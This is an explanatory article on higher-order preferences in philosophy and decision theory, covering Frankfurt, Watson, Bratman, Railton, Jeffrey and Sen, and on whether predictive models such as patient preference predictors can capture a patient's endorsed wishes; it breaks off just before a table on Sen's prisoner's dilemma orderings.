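# Higher-order preferences and whether predictive models can capture them

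## Preferences, preferences about them, and models that predict choices

A higher-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. If a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants not to want it, the second want is a higher-order preference. Philosophers and economists took up the idea in the 1970s in work on free will and rational choice, and medical ethicists later applied it to decisions about patients who cannot decide for themselves. The idea now also bears on programs that several groups of researchers have proposed to predict what such patients would choose. Programs of this kind learn from records of what people choose or say.

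Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, describes a person who always makes the cautious choice about her health and dislikes this about herself, because she sees that she never takes the risks that some benefits require. Suppose that over twenty years her doctors have offered her ten treatments that carried a serious risk and promised a large improvement. She has refused nine of them, each time preferring to play safe and afterwards wishing she were bolder. A program trained only on those ten decisions would output a high probability that she will refuse the eleventh, and it would probably be right. Whether its output would also convey anything about her wish to be bolder depends on what one means by a preference and on what a program does with a record of choices.

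### Preference and revealed preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is comparative because it evaluates one thing relative to another, unlike "she likes tea". It is subjective because "she prefers X to Y" is a claim about her, not about whether X is better than Y. Logicians write X ≻ Y when a person strictly prefers X, X ∼ Y when she is indifferent, and X ≽ Y when she finds X at least as good as Y. If she can compare every pair of options (completeness), and if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z always imply X ≽ Z (transitivity), her preferences rank all the options in a single order, with ties allowed. People often fail both conditions, but most formal work starts from such rankings.

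A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person based on her choices. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists should define preference by choice and drop all reference to mental states. The simplest rule for doing so needs only choice data, or records of which option people took from which set. If a person took X from some set that also contained Y, the observer writes X ≽ Y. If she also never took Y from a set that contained X, the observer writes X ≻ Y. The rule works well when choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who takes X when Y is available should not take Y and leave X from another set containing both.

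People break it for good reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna declines an apple out of politeness when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes it when there is an orange beside it. The simple rule gives both "nothing ≽ apple" and "apple ≽ nothing" for these two choices, so the observer would have to record her as indifferent, although she is not. She would like the apple but does not want to take the last piece of fruit.

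Economists and philosophers disagree about what a revealed preference is. Behaviourists say a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. They point out that people have preferences between things nobody can choose between, such as which lottery prize they win.

All the preferences described so far are first-order preferences, which are between options in the world, such as treatment over no treatment. A higher-order preference is about which preferences to have or to act on, and it is second-order when those preferences are first-order. The smoker is the usual example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a malevolent person who would prefer not to prefer evil actions and a daydreamer who would prefer not to prefer what cannot come true. A conflict between two first-order preferences is not itself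 a second-order preference. A dieter who wants cake and also wants to lose weight has a second-order preference only if she also has a view about wanting the cake. A first-order preference is endorsed when a person on reflection wants to have it or act on it. It is disowned when she feels it or acts on it but on reflection wants not to have it. The cautious patient's preference for the safer treatment is disowned, although she has acted on it nine times out of ten.

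### Four meanings of "second-order"

Writers on these subjects use "second-order" to mean at least four different things, and an argument about one can easily be mistaken for an argument about another.

The oldest of the four is a second-order desire, which is a desire about a desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this notion central to his account of what a person is. He used the term "second-order volition" for the special case of wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, retells his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and thinks she would understand them better if she knew what the craving was like. She has only a second-order desire about the drug, because she wants to desire it but does not want that desire to make her take it. A smoker who is trying to quit has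 a second-order volition, because she wants her desire to abstain to be the one that moves her when someone offers her a cigarette.

Decision theorists and economists have meant something more structured, a ranking of preference rankings. Three dinners, say meat, fish and vegetables, can be put in strict order in six ways. A person who ranks meat first may think it would be better to be someone who ranks vegetables first, then fish, then meat. If she can compare all six orders in this way, she has a ranking of rankings. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey modelled reluctant desires as preferences among preferences in 1974. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that a single ranking is too thin a description of a person and called for a richer structure that includes "metarankings". The short definition in *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011), "a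 preference over preferences", fits this meaning most closely. A metaranking compares whole orderings, whereas a desire about a desire can concern a single craving. A metaranking does not by itself determine which ordering the person acts on.

The cautious patient illustrates a third meaning, an attitude to one's own risk attitude. A risk attitude is how much the spread of possible outcomes matters to a person, beyond their values and probabilities. Makins explains it with a bet on a fair coin that pays £100 on heads and costs £100 on tails. Accepting the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × £100 + 0.5 × (−£100) = £0, the same as declining it. Someone who prefers to decline because the outcomes are less spread out is risk-averse about money, and someone who prefers to accept because they are more spread out is risk-seeking.

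The same holds for health, though caution does not always mean refusing treatment. In another of Makins's examples, a doctor cannot tell whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a disabling one. The available drug cures only the disabling disease and has unpleasant side effects in everybody. Withholding it leads to either the best outcome (no symptoms, no side effects) or the worst, while giving it guarantees something in between, so a risk-averse patient may well want the drug.

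People can approve or disapprove of their own risk attitudes. Besides the over-cautious patient, Makins describes a habitual risk-seeker who enjoys gambling, takes the riskier option in medical and other decisions, and thinks himself foolhardy. Both people object to how they weigh options across many decisions, which need not be a desire for any particular thing. Theorists dispute whether a risk attitude is a kind of desire, but Makins observes that people can have desires about their risk attitudes either way. Makins then asks which risk attitude a doctor should follow.

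Medical ethicists sometimes use the term in a fourth way. In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) uses "second-order preference" for any preference a patient has about how others predict his treatment preferences. His example is Adam, who has not spoken to his mother for years and feels very strongly that she should have no say if he ever becomes unable to decide for himself. Mainz calls this preference second-order because it is one level above the question of which treatment Adam gets. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) also call such preferences second-order, and use the more descriptive term "process" preferences as well. A clearer name is procedural preference, meaning a preference about who decides for a person, how they decide or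 what evidence they use.

A procedural preference need not be about one's own desires. Adam ranks two ways of making a decision, one in which his mother takes part and one in which she does not. His doctors and relatives satisfy or frustrate that preference by what they do, and he could hold it without ever having asked himself whether he approves of his own desires. By the definition given earlier, it is a first-order preference because it is between options in the world, which here are ways of deciding. The smoker's case is different because she wants her own desires to change.

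One wish can combine the two. If the cautious patient told her doctors, "when you decide for me, don't be as timid as I am", her procedural preference would refer to a trait she disowns. But many procedural preferences, including Adam's, don't refer to such a trait, and many smokers who regret smoking have never thought about who should decide for them in hospital. The medical literature contains both ideas, often side by side. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) report that one group of critics wants decisions for patients to reflect their deeper, higher-order values, while another critic, Mainz, is concerned with how others determine patients' preferences.

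### How a model comes to predict a choice

A predictive model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To build one that predicts choices, developers collect past cases and record the option each person chose. They also record the inputs, which are what they know about the person and the options, such as her age, the diagnosis, and the chance of a serious complication. They then fit, or train, the model using a procedure that adjusts the parameters to make the model's probability for the recorded choices as high as it can. The fitted model takes the inputs of a new case and outputs a probability for each option.

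The cautious patient's history is short enough to fit a model to it by hand. The simplest model of her has no inputs and one parameter, p, the probability that she refuses a risky treatment. If her decisions are independent of one another, the probability of her exact sequence of nine refusals and one acceptance is p⁹ × (1 − p). This is about 0.001 when p is 0.5 and about 0.039 when p is 0.9, which is roughly forty times higher and the highest probability that any value of p gives. The fitted model therefore has p = 0.9 and predicts a 90% chance that she will refuse the eleventh offer.

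A more useful model lets the probability vary from case to case. Logistic regression, a common method, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With enough cases, fitting might show that her chance of refusing rises steeply with the risk of a serious complication and barely changes with the length of the hospital stay. An economist could read those weights as a summary of her revealed preferences, including her attitude to risk. Neural networks may have billions of parameters where this model has a handful, but developers commonly use the same principle to train them to predict choices.

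The recorded choices can come from the person herself or from others. The patient preference predictor, a proposed algorithm for patients who cannot decide, would use surveys of what many people would want in hypothetical medical situations. It would infer a patient's choice from the answers of people with similar characteristics. Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version that uses a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. Its developers would then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on material from one individual, which could include her emails and blog posts, past treatment decisions in her health records, and her answers to a series of trade-offs in choice experiments. Some of this material, such as the emails and blog posts, is not choice data in the strict sense.

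A model's output is a prediction rather than a decision, whatever material the model uses. Makins (2024), in *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide*, argues that debates about the patient preference predictor have often confused the two. If a model gives a 90% probability that a patient would refuse a treatment, someone still has to decide whether to withhold it, and medicine has standards for making that decision.

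### Deciding for a patient who cannot decide

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. An unwise choice is not enough to show that she lacks it. The cautious patient has capacity each time she says no, so her doctors must accept her refusal even if they think it is a mistake. Injury, delirium or a stroke can take capacity away for a few hours or permanently. Funer and Hempeler cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked capacity when an important medical decision was due, and reviews that put the average among psychiatric inpatients at 40 to 45%.

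When a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate, often a relative, decides for her. Ideally the surrogate has an advance directive, a document with instructions for such decisions that the patient wrote while she still had capacity. It can state which treatments she accepts or refuses and name who should decide, so one document may record both a treatment preference and a procedural preference. Many people never write one, and existing directives often are too vague for the decision at hand or do not foresee it.

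When a patient has left no explicit instructions, her surrogate is generally expected to use substituted judgement. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that surrogates should "strive to decide as the patient themselves would decide if they had capacity". The usual justification is respect for the patient's former autonomy, because the decision rests on the values she held when she could last decide for herself. Surrogates work from her past decisions, her remarks on related subjects and what they know of her values. If she never had capacity, or nobody knows anything about her preferences or values, they use the best interests standard and choose what would benefit her most.

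Writers disagree somewhat about how far apart these two standards are. Mainz describes a version of the best-interests standard under which, without a directive, doctors decide what is good for the patient regardless of what she would have preferred. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) see more overlap. They argue that a person's preferences are often strong evidence of what is good for her, and that on some views satisfying them is part of her well-being, so a surrogate has reason to look for them under either standard.

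Suppose the cautious patient arrives at the hospital unconscious and without an advance directive, and her doctors can offer either a safe treatment or a risky one that might help her far more. A surrogate who asks what she would have chosen will find that she refused risky options nine times in ten, and a program fitted to the same record will predict a 90% chance of refusal. Her sister may also remember that she often said she wished she were braver.

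## Why an endorsed desire may count for more

The unconscious patient's surrogate has a record of nine refusals and a sister's memory that the patient wished she were braver. Many philosophers think a desire that a person endorses has special authority, either because it has a better claim to be what she really wants or because it is a better guide to what is good for her. That could explain why the patient's wish should outweigh twenty years of choices, which would be hard to see if the wish were just one more fact about her psychology. But these philosophers disagree about what it takes to endorse a desire, and on some of their accounts the patient may not have disowned her caution at all.

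### Frankfurt's account of the will

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in 1971, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Gary Watson (1982) reprinted it in *Free Will* next to his own criticism. Frankfurt starts from first-order desires and uses "want" very broadly. A person can want to do something without feeling anything, without knowing that she wants it, and even if she would rather die than do it. Her will is only the desire that moves her, or would move her, all the way to action. A settled intention is not her will if she acts on a stronger desire when the time comes. On nine occasions the cautious patient's will was her desire to play safe, whatever she had intended on the way to the hospital.

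The therapist who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving, but not to act on it, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. He may have no desire for the drug at present, and he might sensibly make sure he could not get it if the craving came. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's example is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. He must already want to concentrate, at least a little, because a desire he does not have cannot be the one he wants to prevail. Likewise, the cautious patient had a second-order volition only if she felt some pull towards the risky treatments and wanted that pull to win. If she merely wished she felt it, she had, strictly, only a second-order desire.

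Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions make a creature a person. He called a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", a category that includes animals, very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton may be clever and deliberate at length about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its inclinations is the strongest.

Frankfurt illustrated the difference with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act. By forming that volition, Frankfurt argues, he identifies himself with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the other. This is why he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The wanton addict may have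 the same two conflicting desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. All three take the drug, so an observer could not tell them apart by their conduct alone.

In this account, a person has freedom of the will when he is free to have the will he wants. The unwilling addict lacks this freedom, and the wanton lacks it "by default", since there is no will that he wants. The willing addict's will is not free either, because he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But he wants to be moved by his desire for the drug, so Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for it.

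### Why the higher desire should prevail

Suppose the cautious patient wants to be bolder because she admires her brother, a mountaineer, but would rather be free of his influence. She then has a third-order desire not to have her second-order one. If the higher desire always has authority, her wish to be bolder no longer counts against her caution, though a fourth-order desire could reverse this again. Frankfurt admitted that such a series has no theoretical limit, and that often only common sense and "a saving fatigue" end it. This is the regress objection to hierarchical theories, which explain what a person really wants by ranking her desires in orders.

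In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire. This more basic question would remain even if nobody had desires above the second order. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so bringing it into a conflict only adds another competing desire. A person could also be a wanton one level up, with several second-order desires and no concern about which of them prevails.

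Frankfurt partly anticipated this in his 1971 essay, where he argued that when someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work can properly refuse to discuss whether he wants to want that. Watson replied that either the man is just refusing to go on, which is arbitrary, or his decisive commitment settles the matter, in which case higher-order desires are not fundamental. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also finds Frankfurt's reply makeshift. He argues that if a commitment ends the regress by its own strength, Frankfurt has not explained what entitles it to overrule anything.

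Watson's dilemma seems to justify Frankfurt's later concession that being of a higher order is not enough to give a desire authority. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) traces his two main attempts to find what else is needed. In 1987 Frankfurt compared settling on a desire with doing a sum. A person could go on checking her answer for ever, but it is not arbitrary to stop once she is confident that every accurate check would give the same result. Similarly, a commitment is decisive when the person believes that no further accurate inquiry would make her change her mind. The comparison is of limited help because a sum has a right answer for the checks to confirm, whereas a review of one's desires may confirm only that one still feels the same way.

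People also make decisions they do not stand behind, so in 1992 Frankfurt replaced decision with satisfaction. A person is wholehearted about a desire when she endorses it and is satisfied with endorsing it, which means only that she has no interest in making changes. Satisfaction is not a further desire that needs endorsing, so the regress stops. Rostbøll objects that the satisfied person resembles the wanton, who also has no interest in changing his desires. She still differs from him in having a higher-order desire, but Watson had asked what makes that desire hers, and the answer is now a state that may simply have happened to her. Exhaustion, for example, can leave a person with no interest in making changes. Rostbøll concludes that we also have to know how she came to be satisfied.

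By the time of his Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt treats identification as the ordinary condition. People accept most of their motives without noticing, some gladly and others "in weary resignation". A motive becomes external to them when they dissociate themselves from it and try to keep it from having any effect. This makes the cautious patient harder to classify. If she fought her timidity, it was external to her, even though it kept prevailing. If she sighed about it for twenty years and carried on, she may have accepted it as her own, even though she wished to be different. Similarly, according to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), people can see accurately that they are not as they would want to be without treating their shortcomings as alien to them.

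Perhaps not everyone should want to be wholehearted. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues from cases in which being torn contributes to a person's wellbeing. A patient who is torn over a dangerous operation may be seeing her situation correctly.

### Judgements, policies and the capacity to reflect

Watson's own account does not rely on a hierarchy of desires. He distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which means judging it good or worth pursuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face but see nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Together with her factual beliefs, they lead her to judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system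 is whatever moves her to act. She acts unfreely when it moves her to do something she does not judge worth doing.

These judgements are usually about courses of action rather than desires, so they are first-order in the terms used here. Second-order volitions follow from them. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters describes Sharon, who enjoys smoking medical marijuana occasionally but is convinced that she would be a better mother if she gave it up. On Watson's account, this conviction comes first and gives her wish not to want the drug its authority.

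One objection is that values can be as arbitrary as desires. Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* that unless Watson can give reasons for thinking that people evaluate themselves correctly, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. Watson's essay offers a partial reply. A person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others she still holds, so she would have no standpoint from which to reject them all at once. This explains why the questioning has to stop somewhere within her values. It does not show that any particular value is sound, but a theory of what is a person's own may not need to show that.

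Frankfurt and Watson agree that, in extreme cases, a disowned desire can count for nothing. In his lectures, Frankfurt imagines being seized by a desire to kill his beloved son. He denies that this gives him even a weak reason, outweighed by better ones, to do so. Watson treats the squash player's urge in the same way. He allows that an unsatisfied desire can cause suffering, but says this is a reason to get rid of the desire, which a cold shower might do as well as satisfying it. He contrasts a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil with a celibate who sees some value in sex but more in abstinence. The cautious patient is closer to the celibate, because she values safety but dislikes how much weight she gives it. Even if her wish to be bolder has all the authority that Frankfurt or Watson could claim for it, her caution still has some place among her reasons.

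Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on intention and planning, looks for authority in a person's plans. People decide in advance what they will do and fit other things around it, and some of their plans are general policies. A self-governing policy is a policy about which desires to treat as reasons when deliberating. The cautious patient would have one if she had resolved to give her dread of operations no weight in decisions about her health. Bratman thinks such a policy has a better claim to be hers than a passing desire does, because it helps tie her life together over time. Muckle (2023) notes in *Self-Governing Policies* that Bratman combines this with an approach to personal identity that goes back to John Locke, on which such psychological connections help make someone the same person from year to year. Bratman also requires that the policy not conflict with her other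 self-governing policies.

This answers Watson's question better than appealing only to a desire's higher order, because it traces the authority to something the policy does. It also excludes many higher-order desires. Someone can wish for twenty years to be bolder without having a policy of being bold, and the patient may never have adopted one.

Gerald Dworkin, who developed his view at about the same time as Frankfurt, moved from defining autonomy by particular desires to defining it as a capacity. *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) describes this as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy, ethical* gives a similar definition but adds the capacity to act on the desires one endorses. On Dworkin's later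 view, a person who acts on a desire she disowns can still be autonomous, because she can still ask whether she accepts her reasons for acting and do something about it if she does not. Respecting her then means respecting her use of that capacity, and it is less clear that it means picking out her best desires and acting on them for her.

### From what is hers to what is good for her

So far, a desire's authority has meant that it counts as the person's own, as what they really want. Two other philosophers used the same structure to say what is good. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example is a thoughtful addict who desires his high but does not value it, and may hate himself for desiring it. This explains valuing by second-order desire, which Watson thought could not explain it. Lewis then says that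 something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he means after imagining as fully as possible what it would be like.

In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposes that a person's good is what she would want herself to want, or to pursue, if she considered her present situation with full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. The definition says "want herself to want" because someone who already knew everything would have no use for a second medical opinion, but might well want her ignorant self to get one. In another paper from the same year, Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

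Lonnie may wholeheartedly endorse his longing for milk, but drinking it would still be bad for him. So for Railton, what a person actually endorses is at most evidence of what is good for her. If the cautious patient knew how her ten treatments would have turned out, and how she would have felt about each result, she might conclude that her caution had served her well. In a footnote to his lectures, Frankfurt leaves open whether what matters to people depends on what they do care about or on what they would care about if they were properly acquainted with it, and he thinks his theory could accommodate the second view.

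Which kind of authority matters more to a surrogate depends on the standard being applied. A surrogate using substituted judgement needs to know which of the patient's desires are most her own, while one applying the best interests standard needs to know what is good for her and can set aside an endorsed desire that rests on a mistake.

### Endorsement that someone else produced

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions its citizens from before birth to want the lives it has assigned them. Watson points out in his introduction to *Free Will* that these citizens might have second-order volitions and act on them successfully, which would satisfy Frankfurt's definition. He adds in a note that his own theory faces the same difficulty, since the state could condition people's values as easily as their desires.

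Frankfurt accepted the consequence. In the lectures he says that what matters is a person's present effort to define and manage herself, not how she came to be this way. He had already discussed a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted, and held that both may be fully responsible for the addict taking the drug. He compared them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick different switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully, but not solely, responsible for the light going on.

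That answer is reasonable if the question is whom to blame. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, observes that Frankfurt's work moved over twenty-five years from moral responsibility towards an ideal of psychic health, and that one account may not serve both. A surrogate must also consider whether a preference expresses the patient's autonomy. If a domineering husband spent years persuading his wife that she should always refuse expensive care, her sister, acting as surrogate, would have reason to hesitate before treating that refusal as an expression of the wife's autonomy. Learning that the wife was responsible for holding that view would not help the sister decide.

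Others have therefore made history part of the definition. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls the views of Frankfurt and Bratman structural and those of Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele procedural, and it presents the two groups as giving different answers to the regress objection. Dworkin required that people reach their endorsements with "procedural independence", meaning that nobody has subverted their ability to reflect by methods such as hypnosis or manipulation. Christman's survey of the field, *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), describes brainwashing as interference with a person's ability to evaluate her desires and choices critically. Christman later proposed testing whether she would have resisted the process that gave her the desire if she had attended to it at the time.

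Tests like these handle hypnosis well. Upbringing is harder, because everyone gets their first standards from other people and uses them to judge the rest. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a "deferential wife" who gladly puts her husband's wishes before her own in everything and believes that this is a woman's proper role. If she reviewed how she came to believe this, she might approve, because she would be using the standards her upbringing gave her. A test could also require that her values give her own interests due weight, but then it would no longer be a test of whether the desire is hers. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have deemed members of oppressed groups non-autonomous because they failed to meet some criterion of autonomous agency. An observer who discounts a woman's considered wishes because others have oppressed her may wrong her again. It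 seems best to treat signs of manipulation as a reason to look further into what someone endorses, and to require specific evidence before setting it aside.

### When the disowned motive is the better one

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up among slave owners and believes he is helping to steal someone's property. He decides to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways question him, he lies to protect Jim and then reproaches himself for being weak. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because he acts from having come to see Jim as a fellow human being, although he could not put it that way himself. It is no accident that he does the right thing, and the motive he disowns is better than the judgement he endorses.

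Frankfurt can reply that he never claimed endorsed desires are the good ones, since he said in 1971 that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance and that people can form them capriciously. The reply is fair, but it means that an observer who knows a desire is endorsed still does not know whether it is the one to encourage. Frankfurt's and Watson's theories also differ on Huck's later conduct, when he writes a letter to Jim's owner, tears it up, and accepts that he will go to hell for it. Frankfurt could say that by then Huck has identified with his loyalty to Jim. On Watson's 1975 account, that loyalty still conflicts with Huck's professed values. Watson conceded in a later essay that people sometimes fully embrace a course of action without judging it best.

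Arpaly gives another example, this one non-moral. Emily has always thought she should do a doctorate in chemistry, but as a graduate student she grows restless, sad and unwilling to work. Her feelings are responding to many signs that the programme is wrong for her, though she puts them down to laziness. Dropping out against her own judgement would be more rational than staying. The cautious patient could be like Emily. Perhaps she noticed something on each of the nine occasions that made refusing sensible, and her wish to be bolder reflects only what people around her admire.

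Scanlon questions whether an attitude is any less a person's own because they reject it. He imagines a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously when he makes plans. Knowing this, he always goes back to consider her before committing himself. She might appreciate the effort and still reasonably regret that he needs to make it. Her regret makes sense only if his unprompted reactions are as much his own as his considered judgement is.

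Together, these cases show that endorsement does not settle what a person wants or what is good for her. They are still compatible with the weaker claim that when someone has thought about a desire and stands by it, others have a reason to give it more weight. That reason can give way to evidence that she was misinformed, that someone manipulated her, or that her unreflective motives were responding to something her judgement had missed.

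### What an outside observer would have to detect

Even the weaker claim is useful only to someone who can tell which desires a person endorses, and the accounts differ on what an observer should look for. On Frankfurt's 1971 account, endorsement is a desire about a desire, and its clearest traces are a person's efforts to work on her own motives. The unwilling addict, for example, tries everything he can think of to resist his craving. But Frankfurt also remarks that some people are kind without effort and want to be, and their second-order volition may leave no visible trace. The later notion of satisfaction is even harder to observe because it is a lack of interest in changing. Someone who shows no such interest may be wholehearted, or she may never have thought about it.

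A judgement of the kind Watson has in mind shows mostly in what a person says and is prepared to defend. The observer would have to hear her when she is calm, preferably more than once, because Watson notes that a strong desire can affect what someone thinks good for as long as it lasts. He would also have to separate her values from attitudes she merely absorbed. Watson's example is a person whose upbringing has left her averse to divorce, who may call it wicked and feel guilty at the thought of it while seeing no justification for staying married. Watson concedes that valuing and desiring are hard to tell apart by behaviour, since valuing something partly means being disposed to try to get it. Still, if a person never showed any inclination towards what she said she valued, we would stop believing her, so the cautious patient's one acceptance in ten is slight evidence in favour of her wish.

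Bratman's policies show up over time, so an observer would look at what a person counts as a reason when she deliberates, what she arranges in advance, and whether she treats a departure from the pattern as a lapse. A list of her choices would not be enough, because a habit can produce the same list. Dworkin's capacity is most visible when somebody gives the person a reason to reconsider and she does, whichever way she then decides. The procedural views also require a history of her endorsements. Railton's account instead requires the facts about her and her options and a sound estimate of what she would want for herself if she knew them, so the observer need not find any attitude she actually has. A doctor might have more of those facts than she does.

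In *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, Wakeman doubts that asking people about their second-order states is enough to identify them. Wakeman draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that competing descriptions of a person's mental states can fit the same behaviour, which makes it hard to specify what behaviour would be evidence of a second-order state. First-person reports may not settle the matter either, because psychological research suggests that people lack introspective access to their own mental processes.

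The remark the sister remembers, "I wish I were braver", could express a desire about a desire, a judgement that the refusals were mistakes, a resolution the patient kept failing to carry out, or a passing mood after a bad appointment. It would help to know whether the patient ever asked anyone to argue with her when she was about to refuse, whether she still called the refusals mistakes months later, and what she had resolved to do before she went in.

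## Ranking one's own preference rankings

If the patient who said "I wish I were braver" was expressing a preference about her preferences, a logician can write that preference in the same notation as her preference for safe treatments. In 1974, Richard Jeffrey showed how to do this by putting one preference inside another, and Amartya Sen by ranking whole preference orderings. With a formal version, one can also ask whether a higher-order preference is anything more than an ordinary preference with an unusual subject.

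### Preferences inside preferences

Economists commonly treat preferences as comparisons between bundles of goods, such as three loaves and a pint of milk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat them as comparisons between propositions, statements that can be true or false. On that view, someone who prefers smoking to abstaining would rather "I smoke" were true than "I abstain". "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is also true or false, so a person can rank it against other propositions. Jeffrey built his paper *Preference among Preferences* on this observation.

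His example, as Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, reports it, is a heavy smoker. Write S for smoking and A for abstaining. Two things are true of him:

S ≻ A

(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

He prefers smoking to abstaining, and he prefers preferring abstaining to preferring smoking.

The two lines are consistent, because the second means only that the smoker would rather A ≻ S were true. People often prefer what is not the case, as when they prefer sunshine on a wet day. Strict preference is asymmetric, so A ≻ S and S ≻ A cannot both be true of him at once. But the two lines would contradict each other only if anyone who preferred to have a preference thereby had it, and smokers who are struggling to quit show that this is false.

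Jeffrey's wider theory of decision also assigns numbers to such cases. It defines the desirability of a proposition as the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighting each by its probability if the proposition is true. Suppose the smoker is thinking about Saturday evening and sees four possibilities, each with the desirability he assigns it now.

| What happens on Saturday | Probability | Desirability |
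|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking, and smokes | 0.75 | 4 |
| He prefers smoking, but abstains | 0.15 | 0 |
| He prefers abstaining, but smokes out of habit | 0.05 | 2 |
| He prefers abstaining, and abstains | 0.05 | 10 |

The desirability of smoking is (0.75 × 4 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.80, or about 3.9, and that of abstaining is (0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.20, or 2.5, so he prefers to smoke. From the same table, the desirability of preferring to smoke is (0.75 × 4 + 0.15 × 0) / 0.90, or about 3.3, and that of preferring to abstain is (0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.10, or 6, so he would rather have the preference for abstaining. Both lines of Jeffrey's description therefore follow from one consistent set of numbers.

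The result depends on how bad it is to abstain while craving a cigarette. Suppose instead that smoking was worth 4 to him and abstaining 2, whatever he wanted. Preferring to smoke would then rank higher, with an expected value of about 3.7 against 3 for preferring to abstain, because it makes him more likely to smoke. More generally, someone who values preferences only for the actions they lead to, and who tends to act on them, should be content with the ones he has.

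This raises some doubt about the example of the cautious patient. If she cared only about which treatment she received, she could not consistently prefer the safe one while wishing for preferences that would have led her to choose the risky one. Perhaps she minds being timid, apart from how it affects her choices. Or perhaps her ranking of the treatments changes, so that she prefers the safe one in the consulting room and the risky one a week later. In that case, her regret might be an ordinary first-order preference that she formed too late to act on.

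### Sen's metarankings

Sen started from the complaint, in *Rational Fools*, that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces the passage.

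*Rational Fools* contrasts two ways in which people depart from self-interest. In sympathy, another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so relieving it also benefits you. In commitment, you act because you think something is right, even if you expect to be worse off. Sympathy is fairly easy to fit into a single ordering, since the other person's welfare becomes part of yours, but commitment is harder because the ordering that describes what you do differs from the one that describes what is good for you. Commitment led Sen to argue for metarankings.

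Sen (1974) had already applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, which compared three orderings that a prisoner might have. Suppose the police hold Nadia and her partner in separate cells and ask each to confess. If both stay silent, each serves 2 years. If both confess, each serves 10. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 12.

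The table below scores the four outcomes from Nadia's side in three ways, with lower scores better. The selfish ordering counts only her own years in prison. The assurance ordering adds a penalty equal to 5 extra years if she betrays a silent partner. The other-regarding ordering adds her own years to one and a half times her partner's. The numbers are illustrative, but they rank the outcomes in the same three orders that Sen discussed.

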